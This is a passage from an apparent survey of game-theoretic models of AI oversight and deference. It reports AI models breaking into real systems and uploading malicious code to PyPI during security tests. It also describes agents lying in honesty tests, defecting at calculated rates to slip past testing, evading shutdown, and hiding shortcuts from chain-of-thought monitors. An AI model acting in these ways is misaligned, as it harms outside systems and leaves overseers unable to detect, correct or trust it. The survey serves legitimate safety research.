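Benavoli and colleagues recast the problem as a signalling game, in which an informed player sends a message and an uninformed one responds. The overseer's message is a list of comparisons between options. For a retailer's customer-service assistant, the options might be to refund a customer immediately, refuse, or ask for the product back. The assistant estimates the overseer's preferences from the list and proposes an alternative to the current choice. It can then implement the proposal, keep the current choice, or defer to the overseer.

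The solution concept is perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each player's choices must be best given its beliefs, and those beliefs must follow from the other player's strategy by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. The results match those of the original game. Deferring to a rational overseer is never worse than the alternatives, while an agent defers to an error-prone overseer only if it is uncertain about the overseer's preferences. In 1,000 simulations, an agent that kept only its best estimate of the preferences never deferred.

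Requiring equilibrium changes little here, because the model assumes that each overseer can send only one message, an honest one. Even without this assumption, the result for rational overseers would hold under rationalisability, because E[max(U, 0)] is at least max(E[U], 0) for any belief about U, including one the agent reached by misreading the message. When the overseer makes mistakes, deference depends on how uncertain the agent is, so what the agent concludes from the message matters.

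Benavoli and colleagues argue that an overseer has no reason to lie to an agent that is trying to help. This is true if the overseer expects the agent to take the message literally. But if the overseer expected the agent to read every comparison backwards, it would do better to reverse every comparison it sends. Rationality and shared preferences don't rule out this expectation, so a separate belief restriction is needed to ensure honesty.

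A more practical problem is that some options aren't comparable. A person who cares about both cost and fairness may be unable to rank two options when one is cheaper and the other is fairer. Developers who collect preference data usually make people choose anyway, and people may then choose differently on different occasions. This inconsistency would make a perfectly rational person look error-prone to the agent, giving it less reason to defer. Benavoli and colleagues recommend letting people say that they can't choose.

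Benavoli and colleagues also propose making agents accept shutdown without relying on uncertainty, by giving shutdown instructions strict priority over every task. A fixed bonus for complying isn't enough, because if complying were worth 10, an agent with three unfinished tasks worth 4 each would still do better to evade shutdown. With strict priority, no number of tasks can outweigh the instruction, so a rational agent would comply whatever it believed about the overseer. They leave open how to build an agent with such preferences.

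### Asking while the overseer decides whether to look

In all these games, an overseer that receives a question always considers it, but Overman and Bayati study an overseer that may not be paying attention. At each step of a task, a fixed AI policy proposes an action. The agent chooses to take the action ("play") or ask, and the overseer simultaneously chooses to trust or oversee. As in Tong's model, the overseer can change the proposed action only if the agent asks. This is a Markov game because the same players face a series of changing situations.

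Their first guarantee applies to Markov potential games. In these games, a single function Φ of both players' policies tracks what either player gains by changing its own policy:

- agent's value = Φ + a term that depends only on the overseer's policy
- overseer's value = Φ + a term that depends only on the agent's policy

Overman and Bayati also assume that the overseer's separate term doesn't fall when the agent plays instead of asking (the "ask-burden" assumption). Suppose the agent gains by switching from asking to playing in some situation while the overseer's policy stays the same. The agent's gain must then come from a rise in Φ. The overseer's value includes the same rise, and its separate term doesn't fall, so the overseer can't be worse off.

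This guarantee holds for any pair of policies, so it doesn't depend on a solution concept and in that sense still holds under rationalisability. But it covers only changes that actually benefit the agent. An agent that wrongly expects the overseer not to look may play because asking would reduce its payoff, and this may leave both worse off.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the conflicts that make misalignment dangerous. A finite potential game always has an equilibrium in which no player randomises, and the checking game between a misaligned agent and a busy overseer has none, so it can't be a potential game. Overman and Bayati allow for small private differences in reward. If each player's reward differs from a shared one by at most κ per step, a switch that benefits the agent can leave the overseer worse off by at most 4κ ÷ (1 − γ), where γ is the weight on the next step's rewards relative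 to the current step's. When γ is 0.99, this bound is 400κ, so even slight differences could add up over a long task.

The second guarantee assumes that both players receive the same reward, with penalties for unsafe actions, asking and overseeing. If any safe pair of policies exists, some safe pair has the lowest penalty for asking and overseeing, and neither player can improve on it by switching to another safe policy. That pair is a Nash equilibrium among safe policies, though the players won't necessarily find it.

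To see why, take a single step at which the proposed action is certain to be unsafe, with the penalties from one of Overman and Bayati's experiments: 50 for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. Both players get the payoff in the cell:

| | Trust | Oversee |
|---|---|---|
| Play | −50 | −50.1 |
| Ask | −50.1 | −0.2 |

It is an equilibrium for the agent to ask and the overseer to oversee, but also for the agent to play and the overseer to trust. An agent that is certain the overseer will trust it saves 0.1 by playing instead of asking, and an overseer that is certain the agent will play saves 0.1 by trusting instead of overseeing. All four choices are rationalisable, so rationalisability alone doesn't give this guarantee.

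Asking is the better choice if the agent thinks there is more than a 0.2% chance that the overseer is looking, and the same threshold applies to the overseer's belief about the agent. If beliefs are restricted so that each side gives the other at least a 1% chance of doing its part, only asking and overseeing would remain. The disastrous equilibrium requires each side to be nearly certain that the other won't do its part, which could still happen after a long run of uneventful tasks.

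In both experiments, the agent and the overseer learned to coordinate. The first used a grid in which the fixed policy's route ran through lava. At first, each player asked or oversaw about half the time, so each had ample evidence that the other might respond. Unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero. In the second experiment, language models played both roles in simulated office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. On unfamiliar tasks, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the overseer oversaw 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones. These results show that learning can reach the safe equilibrium when both sides are trained on the same reward. Neither experiment included human overseers, who bring their own preferences and habits.

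### Several agents

Overman and Bayati note that potential games can have any number of players, and hope that their guarantees will extend to many agents and many people. Benavoli and colleagues expect that deception could arise in larger groups, although it does not occur in their two-player game.

Even without deception, a second agent weakens the original argument for waiting. Suppose two agents both share the overseer's preferences, and either can carry out the action worth +4 or −2. The overseer gets to decide only if both wait. If one agent thinks the other will wait with probability r, its own expected payoff from waiting is:

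2r + 1 × (1 − r) = 1 + r

Acting is worth 1, so waiting is better if there is any chance that the other agent will wait too. But an agent that is certain the other will act gains nothing by waiting, so both may act even though they trust the overseer completely. If asking reduces the payoff by k, each agent waits only if it thinks the probability that the other will wait is greater than k. If k is 0.3, an agent that gives the other a 20% chance of waiting would act, and belief in the overseer's rationality would no longer be enough to make it defer.

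## When the agent and the overseer picture the game differently

In most of the games so far, the agent and the overseer could be wrong about each other's preferences and expectations, but they agreed on which moves were possible, who could see what, and what each preference type wanted. A real agent may be wrong about these things too. It may not know what its overseer can see or is trying to find out.

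### An agent that misreads its test

*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) describes a human who tests an AI agent before deciding whether to deploy it. The agent's capability is high with probability 0.1 and low with probability 0.9. The agent knows its capability and reports either high or low. The human is testing the agent's honesty, but the agent believes that the human is testing for dangerous capabilities and that this is common knowledge.

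| | The real test | The test the agent pictures |
|---|---|---|
| What the human sees | The capability and the report | Only the report |
| Human's payoff from deploying | 1 if the report is true, −5 if it is false | 1 if the capability is low, −5 if it is high |
| Human's payoff from not deploying | 0 | 0 |
| Agent's payoff | 1 if deployed, −1 if not | The same |

In the real test, the human can see whether the report is true and deploys the agent only if it is. An agent that understood the test would need just one level of belief in rationality to work this out. It would always tell the truth and get 1.

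Instead, the agent plans to report low capability whatever its true capability. In the test it pictures, the human learns nothing from this report and still thinks high capability is 10% likely. Deploying is then worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 to the human, so the agent expects to be deployed every time. This works nine times in ten, when the report is true. When the agent's capability is high, the human sees the lie and refuses. The agent's average payoff is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, less than honesty would have given it, because the agent wants only to be deployed and its plan makes that less likely.

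The agent's only mistake in reasoning is its starting point. Extra levels of reasoning wouldn't help, because the agent would apply them to the wrong game.

The human also loses a little, getting 0.9 on average instead of 1, but learns that the agent would lie when it expects to benefit. An agent that recognised an honesty test would tell the truth to get deployed, whatever its attitude to lying, so the test can reveal this only if the agent misreads it.

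### Games within beliefs

Foxabbott and colleagues draw each picture of the game as a multi-agent influence diagram (MAID), a network that shows the chance events, decisions and payoffs, and what each player sees when deciding. They then define a subjective model as a diagram together with each player's beliefs about which subjective model is correct. The definition refers to itself, which lets two models represent every level of belief in the example:

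| Model | Test it contains | Human is certain of | Agent is certain of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Honesty | The real model | The pictured model |
| Pictured | Capability | The pictured model | The pictured model |

We can find what the human thinks the agent thinks the human believes by starting in the first row and moving from model to model. The human is certain of the real model. In that model, the agent is certain of the pictured model, in which the human is certain that the test is about capability. No common prior that gives the real model positive probability could produce these beliefs.

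Under mild conditions, games of this kind have Nash equilibria, but some of them make little sense. The human's strategy has to cover both the real test and the pictured one. Since the human is certain that the pictured test isn't taking place, that part of the strategy doesn't affect anything the human cares about, and the human could choose it at random. If the human deploys at random in the pictured test, the agent can't improve its chances by changing its report. Always reporting low capability is then a best response, and the two strategies form an equilibrium.

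But the agent thinks the human believes in the pictured test. If the agent always reports low capability, a rational human who believed in that test would always deploy it, for an expected payoff of 0.4. So in this equilibrium the agent expects the human to choose irrationally, which common belief in rationality rules out. Similarly, in the off-switch game, an overseer that expected never to be asked could plan to answer badly.

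Foxabbott and colleagues propose a different solution for players whose beliefs about beliefs stop at some depth. At the bottom, a player treats everyone else's behaviour as fixed, so it faces an ordinary decision problem. The procedure finds that player's best response, puts it in place of the player's beliefs one level up, and repeats until it reaches the real game. With three levels, the example works like this:

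1. The agent thinks the human expects truthful reports. In the pictured test, a human with that expectation deploys the agent only if it reports low capability.
2. The agent's best response is to report low capability every time.
3. The human foresees this, but can see the true capability, and so deploys the agent only when its report is true.

This recursive best-response solution gives the outcome described above. Foxabbott and colleagues say it is guaranteed to respect common knowledge of rationality, but that claim is too strong for their own example. The human in step 1 assumes that reports are truthful. They suggest this may be because the human doesn't see the agent as maximising anything. Belief in rationality therefore stops at the lowest level of the recursion, as it does in level-k models.

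A restriction on players' beliefs can conflict with common belief in rationality. Suppose it were common belief that the human expects truthful reports. A rational human in the pictured test would deploy only after a report of low capability, so a rational agent would always report low capability. The human could not both expect truthful reports and believe the agent rational. Belief restrictions on the busy overseer in the checking game led to the same kind of contradiction.

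If the agent doesn't assume that the human expects truthful reports, either report is rationalisable in the test it pictures. The agent might think the human expects every agent to claim high capability and would be suspicious of one that didn't. It would then always claim high capability. In the real test, that claim is false nine times in ten, and the agent's average payoff falls to 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. How badly the agent does therefore depends on both its mistake about the test and what it assumes the human expects.

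### False beliefs about beliefs

The agent in this example is wrong about both the test and what the human believes. In *Capturing Misalignment*, Guarino and Ziegler (2025) study the second kind of error, which they call misalignment. This sense of the word does not concern goals, so an agent that wants exactly what its overseer wants can still be misaligned.

In the main example, Ann is certain that it will rain in Paris tomorrow and thinks that she and Bob commonly believe this. Bob is certain that it won't rain and thinks that he and Ann commonly believe that. If it rains, Ann is right about the weather but wrong about Bob's beliefs. Beliefs can be misaligned even when a player isn't certain of the mistaken belief. It is enough that, at any level, a player gives some probability to beliefs that the other player doesn't hold, according to an outside analyst who might have obtained the beliefs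 by asking.

The standard way to model beliefs, with a list of types for each player, hides this error. The lists must include every type that any listed type thinks possible. To describe Ann's beliefs, the analyst must add a type of Bob who is certain of rain, and to describe Bob's, a type of Ann who is certain of dry weather. The model then has two types of each player and doesn't mark which ones exist only in the other player's beliefs.

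The same thing can happen in the checking game when everyone knows that the agent is misaligned (in the usual sense) and the overseer is busy. Suppose the real agent asks because it is certain the overseer will check, and the real overseer trusts the agent because it correctly expects the agent to ask. To explain why the agent expects a check, the model must also include the other two versions described earlier, the overseer that checks and the agent that acts. An analyst who treats all four versions as possible must allow for the agent acting, but one who knows which two are real can rule it out.

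A set of types is belief-closed if its members consider only other members possible. Guarino and Ziegler prove that the set of real types is misaligned exactly when it is not belief-closed. Checking belief-closure is therefore a simple test for misalignment. When the real types are misaligned, the usual tools don't work on them alone, so Guarino and Ziegler build a separate model for each player, containing the real types and any further types that player's beliefs require.

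This changes a classic result of Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey, that under certain conditions rational players will not trade merely because they have different information. When the players' separate models differ and contain imaginary types, such trade can occur even if each model meets the corresponding conditions. Guarino and Ziegler concede that an analyst could get the same predictions from a single model by discarding the imaginary types at the end. They keep the models separate to show where the predictions come from.

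### Working backwards from a puzzling choice

An overseer seldom knows which types are real, so when it sees a strange choice, it usually has to work out what the agent could have been thinking.

Hypergame theory, which began in the 1970s, gives each player their own version of the game. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (2025) calls a hypergame first-level if nobody realises that the versions differ, and second-level if at least one player does. The evaluation game is second-level because the human knows that the agent has misread the test.

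*Hypergame Rationalisability* (Trencsenyi, 2025) describes a program that works backwards from a pair of choices that looks irrational in a given game. The program lists the versions of the game that each player might have in mind and keeps those that justify the choices. The strict standard requires the pair to be a Nash equilibrium in both players' versions. A weaker one requires only that each player's choice belong to some equilibrium of that player's own version.

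One test case is cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. Defecting is better for a selfish player whatever the other does. Trencsenyi lets each player be selfish, altruistic, hostile or cooperative (valuing both players' gains), and lets each hold any of these views of the other. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in a player's version of the game if that player is altruistic or cooperative and thinks the other is one of the two. This gives four versions for each player and 4 × 4 = 16 combinations. Someone who saw only that both players cooperated could not tell which combination was correct.

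The other case is the fall of France in 1940, where the search finds only one answer. The French command considered only German attacks on the Maginot Line or in the north, and reinforced the north. Germany attacked through the Ardennes. If the Germans had thought that France might also prepare a counter-attack there, their equilibrium strategy in their version of the game would have been to attack in the north. The Ardennes attack is part of an equilibrium only if they were sure that the French would go north. But the answer is unique because Trencsenyi fixed so much beforehand, including the French version of the game and the assumption that whatever was good for one side was equally bad for the other.

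An overseer who saw a highly capable agent report low capability would be closer to the first case. The agent might have mistaken the test for a capability test, understood it and preferred not to be deployed, or reported the wrong thing by accident. The report fits all three explanations, so the overseer could learn more by repeating the test and telling the agent plainly that it is about honesty. An agent that had only misread the test will now tell the truth if it believes the overseer, while one that wants to avoid deployment will lie again.

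Searching for equilibria can also suggest a misunderstanding where there is none. In the checking game, a misaligned agent may act while a busy overseer trusts it. The program looks only for equilibria in definite choices, and none contains this pair, so the search would have to give at least one player a distorted version of the game. Ordinary rationalisability explains the same outcome with both players seeing the game correctly, because the overseer guessed wrong about what the agent would do.

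### An agent that can't tell a test from the real thing

The agent in the evaluation game is certain of something false. A more careful agent might understand the whole arrangement but not know whether it is currently being tested or deployed. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) models an AI coding assistant in this position. A company runs the assistant on 1,000 tests and, if it passes them all, uses it 10,000 times. On each task the assistant either complies, by writing secure code, or defects, by writing code with a hidden weakness. The company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned and would like to defect once deployed.

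A simple argument for safety assumes that a misaligned assistant defects on a fixed 1% of tasks. It would then pass 1,000 tests with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so a clean record would be almost conclusive evidence of safety.

A strategic assistant would adjust how often it defects. Suppose tests and real tasks look exactly alike and the assistant remembers nothing from one task to the next. The best it can do is choose a single probability p of defecting on any task. Let N be the number of tests and M the number of real tasks. A defection in deployment is worth 1 to the assistant, compliance in deployment is worth u, and not being deployed is worth 0. The assistant maximises its chance of passing multiplied by what it gains afterwards:

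(1 − p)ᴺ × [p + (1 − p)u] × M

Writing q for 1 − p turns this into qᴺ × [1 − (1 − u)q] × M, which is highest when (N + 1)(1 − u)q = N. The best probability of defecting is therefore:

p = 1 − [1 ÷ (1 − u)] × [N ÷ (N + 1)]

If the assistant gets nothing from compliance, u is 0 and p is 1/1,001, so it defects on about one task in a thousand. It then has a 37% chance of passing all the tests, and if it passes, it defects about ten times in deployment. A clean record lowers the company's estimate that the assistant is misaligned only from 50% to about 27%.

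In this model, a misaligned assistant would defect a tenth as often if the company ran ten times as many tests. The company could then expect only one defection in deployment, but testing would be no more likely to catch the assistant, which would still have about a 37% chance of passing.

The result depends heavily on u being zero. If compliance were worth even a thousandth as much as a defection, the assistant would never defect, because it would lose too much by failing a test. If complying were as bad for it as defecting was good, it would defect on about half of all tasks and almost certainly fail. The 37% figure applies only to an assistant that is indifferent between complying in deployment and not being deployed.

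The company also has to recognise every defection in the tests, and the assistant must be unable to tell when it is being tested. An assistant that can tell tests from deployment, and cares only about deployment, can comply in the tests and defect afterwards, so passing them shows little about what it will do once deployed. Kovařík and colleagues warn against concluding from the model that enough tests would make the harm arbitrarily small.

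### Models that discounted the evidence

All these models fix an agent's picture of its situation at the start. Foxabbott and colleagues even assume that players never observe anything that all their subjective models rule out. Real agents collect evidence as they work, and may handle it badly.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the AI company Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. In each test, a model had to find a secret on a fictional company's machine. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

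Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of the cases in July and said the models seemed to think the real targets were part of the simulation. In September the company withdrew that explanation because it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the code, and the model used a password or key leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. It kept describing the internet as a simulation, and clearly recognised signs of the real internet at only 1% of its steps. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence by itself, the copies classed 79% of it as coming from real systems.

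Someone certain of being in a simulation can explain away any single observation, since a good enough simulation could produce it. So the gap between 79% and 1% doesn't by itself prove that the model reasoned badly. The change in its answers over time is harder to defend. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model decided to upload the code, the answer was yes in up to 88% of samples. Within about 200 steps, that had fallen to roughly 15%, although the model kept encountering signs that the internet was real. If it had been weighing the evidence fairly, it should have become less sure that it was in a simulation.

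Anthropic also reran parts of the records with altered evidence, to see whether the models would behave differently:

| Model | What Anthropic added | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Signs that the target was real | It said the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but went ahead about as often as before |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was on the public internet | It never uploaded the code by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so |
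| An internal research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the situation was real | It backed off in every run, up from 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | It engaged the target in 67% of runs, compared with 69% before |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A notice from the target that access was not permitted | It engaged the target in 23% of runs, mostly just to read data |

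Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but was mistaken about having permission. When Anthropic asked, the model usually said that it was authorised, and it thought the company had most likely made an arrangement with the organisers of the exercise. This case comes closest to what Guarino and Ziegler describe, because the model was wrong about what other people had agreed to, and correcting that mistake changed its behaviour.

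The results for Claude Mythos 5 are harder to interpret, because the model's statements changed while its choices didn't. Perhaps the statements didn't reflect the belief that guided its actions. Or perhaps they did, and the model cared so little about real harm that only near-certainty would stop it. For example, if finishing the task has a value of 1 and harming a real system has a value of −1.1, an agent should go ahead until it is about 91% sure that the system is real. Both explanations fit the finding that hints had no effect but a plain statement did. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found weak evidence that it had doubts it didn't express, but considers this evidence inconclusive.

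The incidents show that a capable agent can hold a false belief about its situation for hours, or at least act as if it does, and do real damage. They don't show an agent reasoning strategically about its overseers. Anthropic found no sign that the models tried to hide what they had done, coordinate with other agents, pursue their own goals or evade oversight. The assistant in Kovařík and colleagues' model would behave well whenever it knew it was in a test. Claude Mythos 5 did the reverse, reasoning that its actions were harmless because of the supposed simulation.

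The incidents don't rule out strategic reasoning either, since a model's written reasoning may be incomplete. Claude Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when Anthropic told it that the operators wouldn't read them, and in 13% otherwise. The effect is small, but it suggests that the model's answers depended partly on who it thought would read them.

Anthropic then built simulated versions of the most serious incident. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. The newer models took these actions only after saying that their surroundings were simulated, and this time they were right. These runs therefore can't show how the models would behave if they wrongly believed they were in a simulation.

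An overseer can also adopt the agent's picture of the game. When Anthropic ran one of its AI monitors over the record of the PyPI incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because it concluded from the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

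## When the overseer can read or predict the plan

Anthropic's monitor read the model's written reasoning as well as its actions. An overseer that reads an agent's reasoning early enough may learn the agent's plan before the agent carries it out. The overseer might also inspect the agent's code, or watch a copy of the agent do the same task. In each case, if the agent switched from asking to acting, that might also change the overseer's choice.

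Standard rationalisability rules this out, because a player holds its belief about the other player fixed when comparing two choices. If a misaligned agent in the checking game thinks a check is 10% likely, it uses that figure for both asking and acting, so acting has an expected payoff of 3 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 2.6. If the agent instead thinks a plan to act would prompt a check 80% of the time, the expected payoff of acting is 3 × 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.2, and the agent does better to ask.

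If the overseer always reads the finished plan before choosing, an analyst can treat the agent as moving first. A busy overseer will then check if it reads that the agent plans to act, so a misaligned agent will ask instead. Modelling the agent as the first mover is harder when the overseer's reading is unreliable, or when each side can pick up signs of what the other intends, because one player might respond to a leak, that response might leak too, and so on without end.

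### Translucent players

Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, avoid this regress by keeping the original game and changing what the players may believe. A translucent player may believe that if it switched strategies, the other player would notice and switch too. In their example, two firms each decide whether to sue the other. Suing gains a firm r, and being sued costs it a larger amount p, so by ordinary reasoning both sue. But suppose each firm expects the other not to sue, thinks its own decision to sue would leak with probability ε, and thinks the other would respond to a leak by suing too. Switching to suing then changes its expected payoff by r − εp. If r is 1 and p is 20, neither firm sues when each thinks a leak is more than 5% likely.

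To define rationality for such players, Halpern and Pass use states, each of which specifies what every player does and believes. A function f gives the state f(ω, s′) that would result if the player switched to s′ in state ω. Let P(ω) be the probability the player assigns to ω, and t(ω) the other player's strategy there. A player that chooses s is rational if, for every alternative s′:

Σ P(ω) × u(s, t(ω)) ≥ Σ P(ω) × u(s′, t(f(ω, s′)))

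The left side uses what the player thinks the other will do, and the right side uses what it thinks the other would do after the switch.

A player counterfactually believes a claim if it is certain that the claim is true and would remain true whichever strategy the player switched to. Common counterfactual belief in rationality builds on this in levels:

- A player meets level 1 if it is rational.
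- A player meets level k + 1 if it is rational and counterfactually believes that the other players meet level k.

The condition holds when every player meets every level. It requires the agent to believe that the overseer would still be rational if the agent switched to acting, but not that acting would then be rational for the agent.

### Removing minimax-dominated strategies

Ordinary strict dominance compares two strategies against the same choice by the other player. That is no longer a good reason to delete a strategy, since a translucent player may expect a different response to each. Halpern and Pass therefore use a more demanding test. Strategy s′ minimax-dominates s if:

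min over t of u(s′, t) > max over t of u(s, t)

Here t ranges over the other player's remaining strategies, so the worst result of s′ must be better than the best result of s. If this holds for some s′, no counterfactual belief can justify s. If it holds for no s′, a player can justify s by expecting the most favourable response to s and the least favourable response to any alternative.

Halpern and Pass prove that the strategies players can choose under common counterfactual belief in rationality are exactly those that survive repeated removal of minimax-dominated strategies. The order of removal doesn't matter, as with strict dominance. If the players also believe that one player's switching strategies would not change the other's strategy or beliefs, common counterfactual belief in rationality yields the ordinary rationalisable strategies.

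The procedure can still remove a lot. In the larger checking game, stalling gives the agent at most 0 and asking gives it at least 1, so the procedure removes stalling. Once stalling is removed, auditing gives the overseer at most 0 and checking gives it 1, so the procedure removes auditing too.

Only pure strategies count as dominating ones here. Suppose an agent could delete records by either of two routes, and the overseer could watch only one. A route is worth 3 to the agent if it is unwatched and 0 if it is watched, while asking is worth 1. Choosing a route by coin toss is worth 1½ on average whichever one the overseer watches, which is more than asking. But the agent can still justify asking, because it may believe that the overseer would watch whichever route the agent switched to.

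### A diligent overseer that trusts

Suppose everyone knows that the agent in the original checking game is misaligned and the overseer diligent. By ordinary reasoning, checking strictly dominates trusting, so the overseer checks and the agent asks. With translucent players, the best and worst payoffs overlap:

| Choice | Worst payoff | Best payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks | 1 | 1 |
| The agent acts | −1 | 3 |
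| The overseer checks | 1 | 3 |
| The overseer trusts | 0 | 2 |

For each player, neither choice minimax-dominates the other, so the procedure removes nothing. The overseer may trust the agent because it expects the agent to ask, which gives the overseer a payoff of 2, and thinks the agent would notice a switch to checking and respond by acting, which would give the overseer only 1. The agent may ask because it thinks the overseer would notice a plan to act and respond by checking.

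The agent's belief is easy to defend, since an overseer that noticed such a plan would want to check. The overseer's belief is much odder. The overseer has to think that the agent would still be rational after the switch, but an agent that correctly recognised a check would ask, because acting would give it −1. The overseer must therefore expect the agent to notice that something had changed and misread it, perhaps by taking a slow reply as a sign that nobody was looking. If the players commonly believed that anyone who noticed a switch would identify the new choice correctly, trusting would again be irrational for the overseer, because checking would give it 3 if the agent noticed and 1 more than trusting if the agent didn't.

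The overseer must also think this misreading fairly likely. Halpern and Pass suggest that when a player considers switching, no probability in its beliefs about the other player should change by more than ε. Setting ε to 0 gives ordinary rationalisability, and setting it to 1 removes the limit. They leave the values in between for later work, but the checking game is simple enough to solve. An overseer that is certain the agent will ask gets 2 from trusting and, at worst, 3(1 − ε) + ε = 3 − 2ε from checking. Trusting is therefore rational only if ε is at least ½, and no other belief about the agent lowers that threshold. If ε is below ½, the ordinary conclusion stands.

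### How readable the agent has to think it is

Translucency helps more when the overseer would otherwise trust a misaligned agent. Without translucency, acting is the misaligned agent's only rationalisable choice when a busy overseer is confident that the agent is aligned. Let α be the probability the agent assigns to the overseer noticing a plan to act and checking. Acting is worth 3 − 4α to an agent that otherwise expects trust, so the agent asks instead of acting when α is at least ½. The threat to check is credible even from a busy overseer, because it would rather check an agent that acts than trust it.

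Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, use the same idea to explain why people cooperate in one-off, anonymous experiments. In their prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player a benefit b. A player who means to cooperate thinks the other will cooperate with probability β, but would detect a decision to defect with probability α and then defect too. Cooperating is worth βb − c and defecting (1 − α)βb, so cooperating is better when:

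αβb > c

With b at 3, c at 1 and β at 0.8, α has to be above about 42%, which is high for two strangers at separate computers. Capraro and Halpern argue that people carry this belief over from everyday life, where others often can tell, and cite experiments in which liars overestimated how easily others could detect their lies.

In this model, a player's choice depends on whether it believes the other player would notice, not on whether the other player really would. Likewise, an overseer that never reads an agent's reasoning could still deter the agent if the agent thought its reasoning was being read. Even careful reading would have no deterrent effect on an agent that thought its reasoning was private.

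Suppose the overseer runs a copy of the agent and checks exactly when the copy acts, and the copy makes the same choice as the agent with probability m. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe two ways to reason about a copy. Evidential decision theory treats one's own choice as evidence of what the copy does. Acting is then worth 3 − 4m, so the agent asks when m is at least ½. Causal decision theory holds the copy's choice fixed because the agent's choice doesn't cause it, so an agent following this theory will act if it thinks the copy probably asked. They report that some learning methods produce behaviour closer to the first theory and others behaviour closer to the second. An overseer that relies on copies for deterrence would need to know which kind of agent it has.

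### Programs that read each other's code

If each side can read the other's code, neither has to guess how the other would react. In a program game, two people each submit a program that can read the other program before it chooses an action. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) defines a program equilibrium as a pair of programs where neither person would gain by submitting a different one.

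Conitzer and Oesterheld illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other gets 0. If both submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, both cooperate and neither can gain by submitting a different program. But if the two programs differed by even one line of code, the cooperation would end. A more robust program cooperates 1% of the time and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what it does. The 1% stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. An opponent that always defected against this program would average 0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.03, compared with the 3 it would get by always cooperating.

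These equilibria are not limited to cooperation that everyone would welcome. According to a general result in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the other could hold it to. In the checking game with a diligent overseer, that includes outcomes the overseer should want to avoid:

- The agent's program acts a quarter of the time if the overseer's program is the one below, and otherwise always acts.
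- The overseer's program trusts the agent if the agent's program is the one above, and otherwise checks.

Each side gets 1½ on average. If the overseer submitted a program that always checks, the agent would always act and the overseer would get 1. If the agent submitted any other program, the overseer would check and the agent would get at most 1. So this is an equilibrium, although the overseer would have got 3 if neither side could read the other's code. The agent's code also shows why it can be rational to believe that a switch to checking would make the agent act, which seemed odd before. The agent would lose by acting, but its program commits it to doing so.

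The ordinary outcome, in which the overseer checks and the agent asks, is still an equilibrium between programs that ignore each other. An overseer can avoid the worse equilibria simply by keeping its own program private, because the agent can't make its threat depend on a program it can't read.

Even when only the overseer can read code, the code may not reveal what the agent will do on a particular run. Suppose a busy overseer reads a program that acts at random 49% of the time. The overseer's expected payoff is 2 × 0.51 = 1.02 from trusting and 1 from checking, so it trusts the agent, whose expected payoff is then 0.51 + 3 × 0.49 = 1.98. If the overseer could read the plan for that run, it would check exactly when the agent was about to act.

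Program equilibrium also assumes that everyone knows the programs, and Halpern and Pass say it is unclear how to define common belief in rationality in that setting. One could apply rationalisability to the people who submit the programs, but Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that this leaves open how the agent itself should reason. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, lists as an open problem which solution concepts are correct for interactions between AI systems that may share code or reasoning. It suggests that subgame perfection, which requires equilibrium play from every point in the game onwards, may be too narrow when AI systems can credibly commit themselves. Backwards rationalisability has the same limitation, because it would treat the agent's threat to act under a check as one that no rational agent would carry out.

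### Whether the written plan is the real one

Language models often write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring this reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave. It warns that some misbehaviour will still go unnoticed and that the opportunity to monitor models this way may be fragile.

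A training run at Google shows one way to damage an overseer's ability to read a model's plan. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. According to Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model's use of terms associated with shortcuts fell by 61% during the run, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were about 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned.

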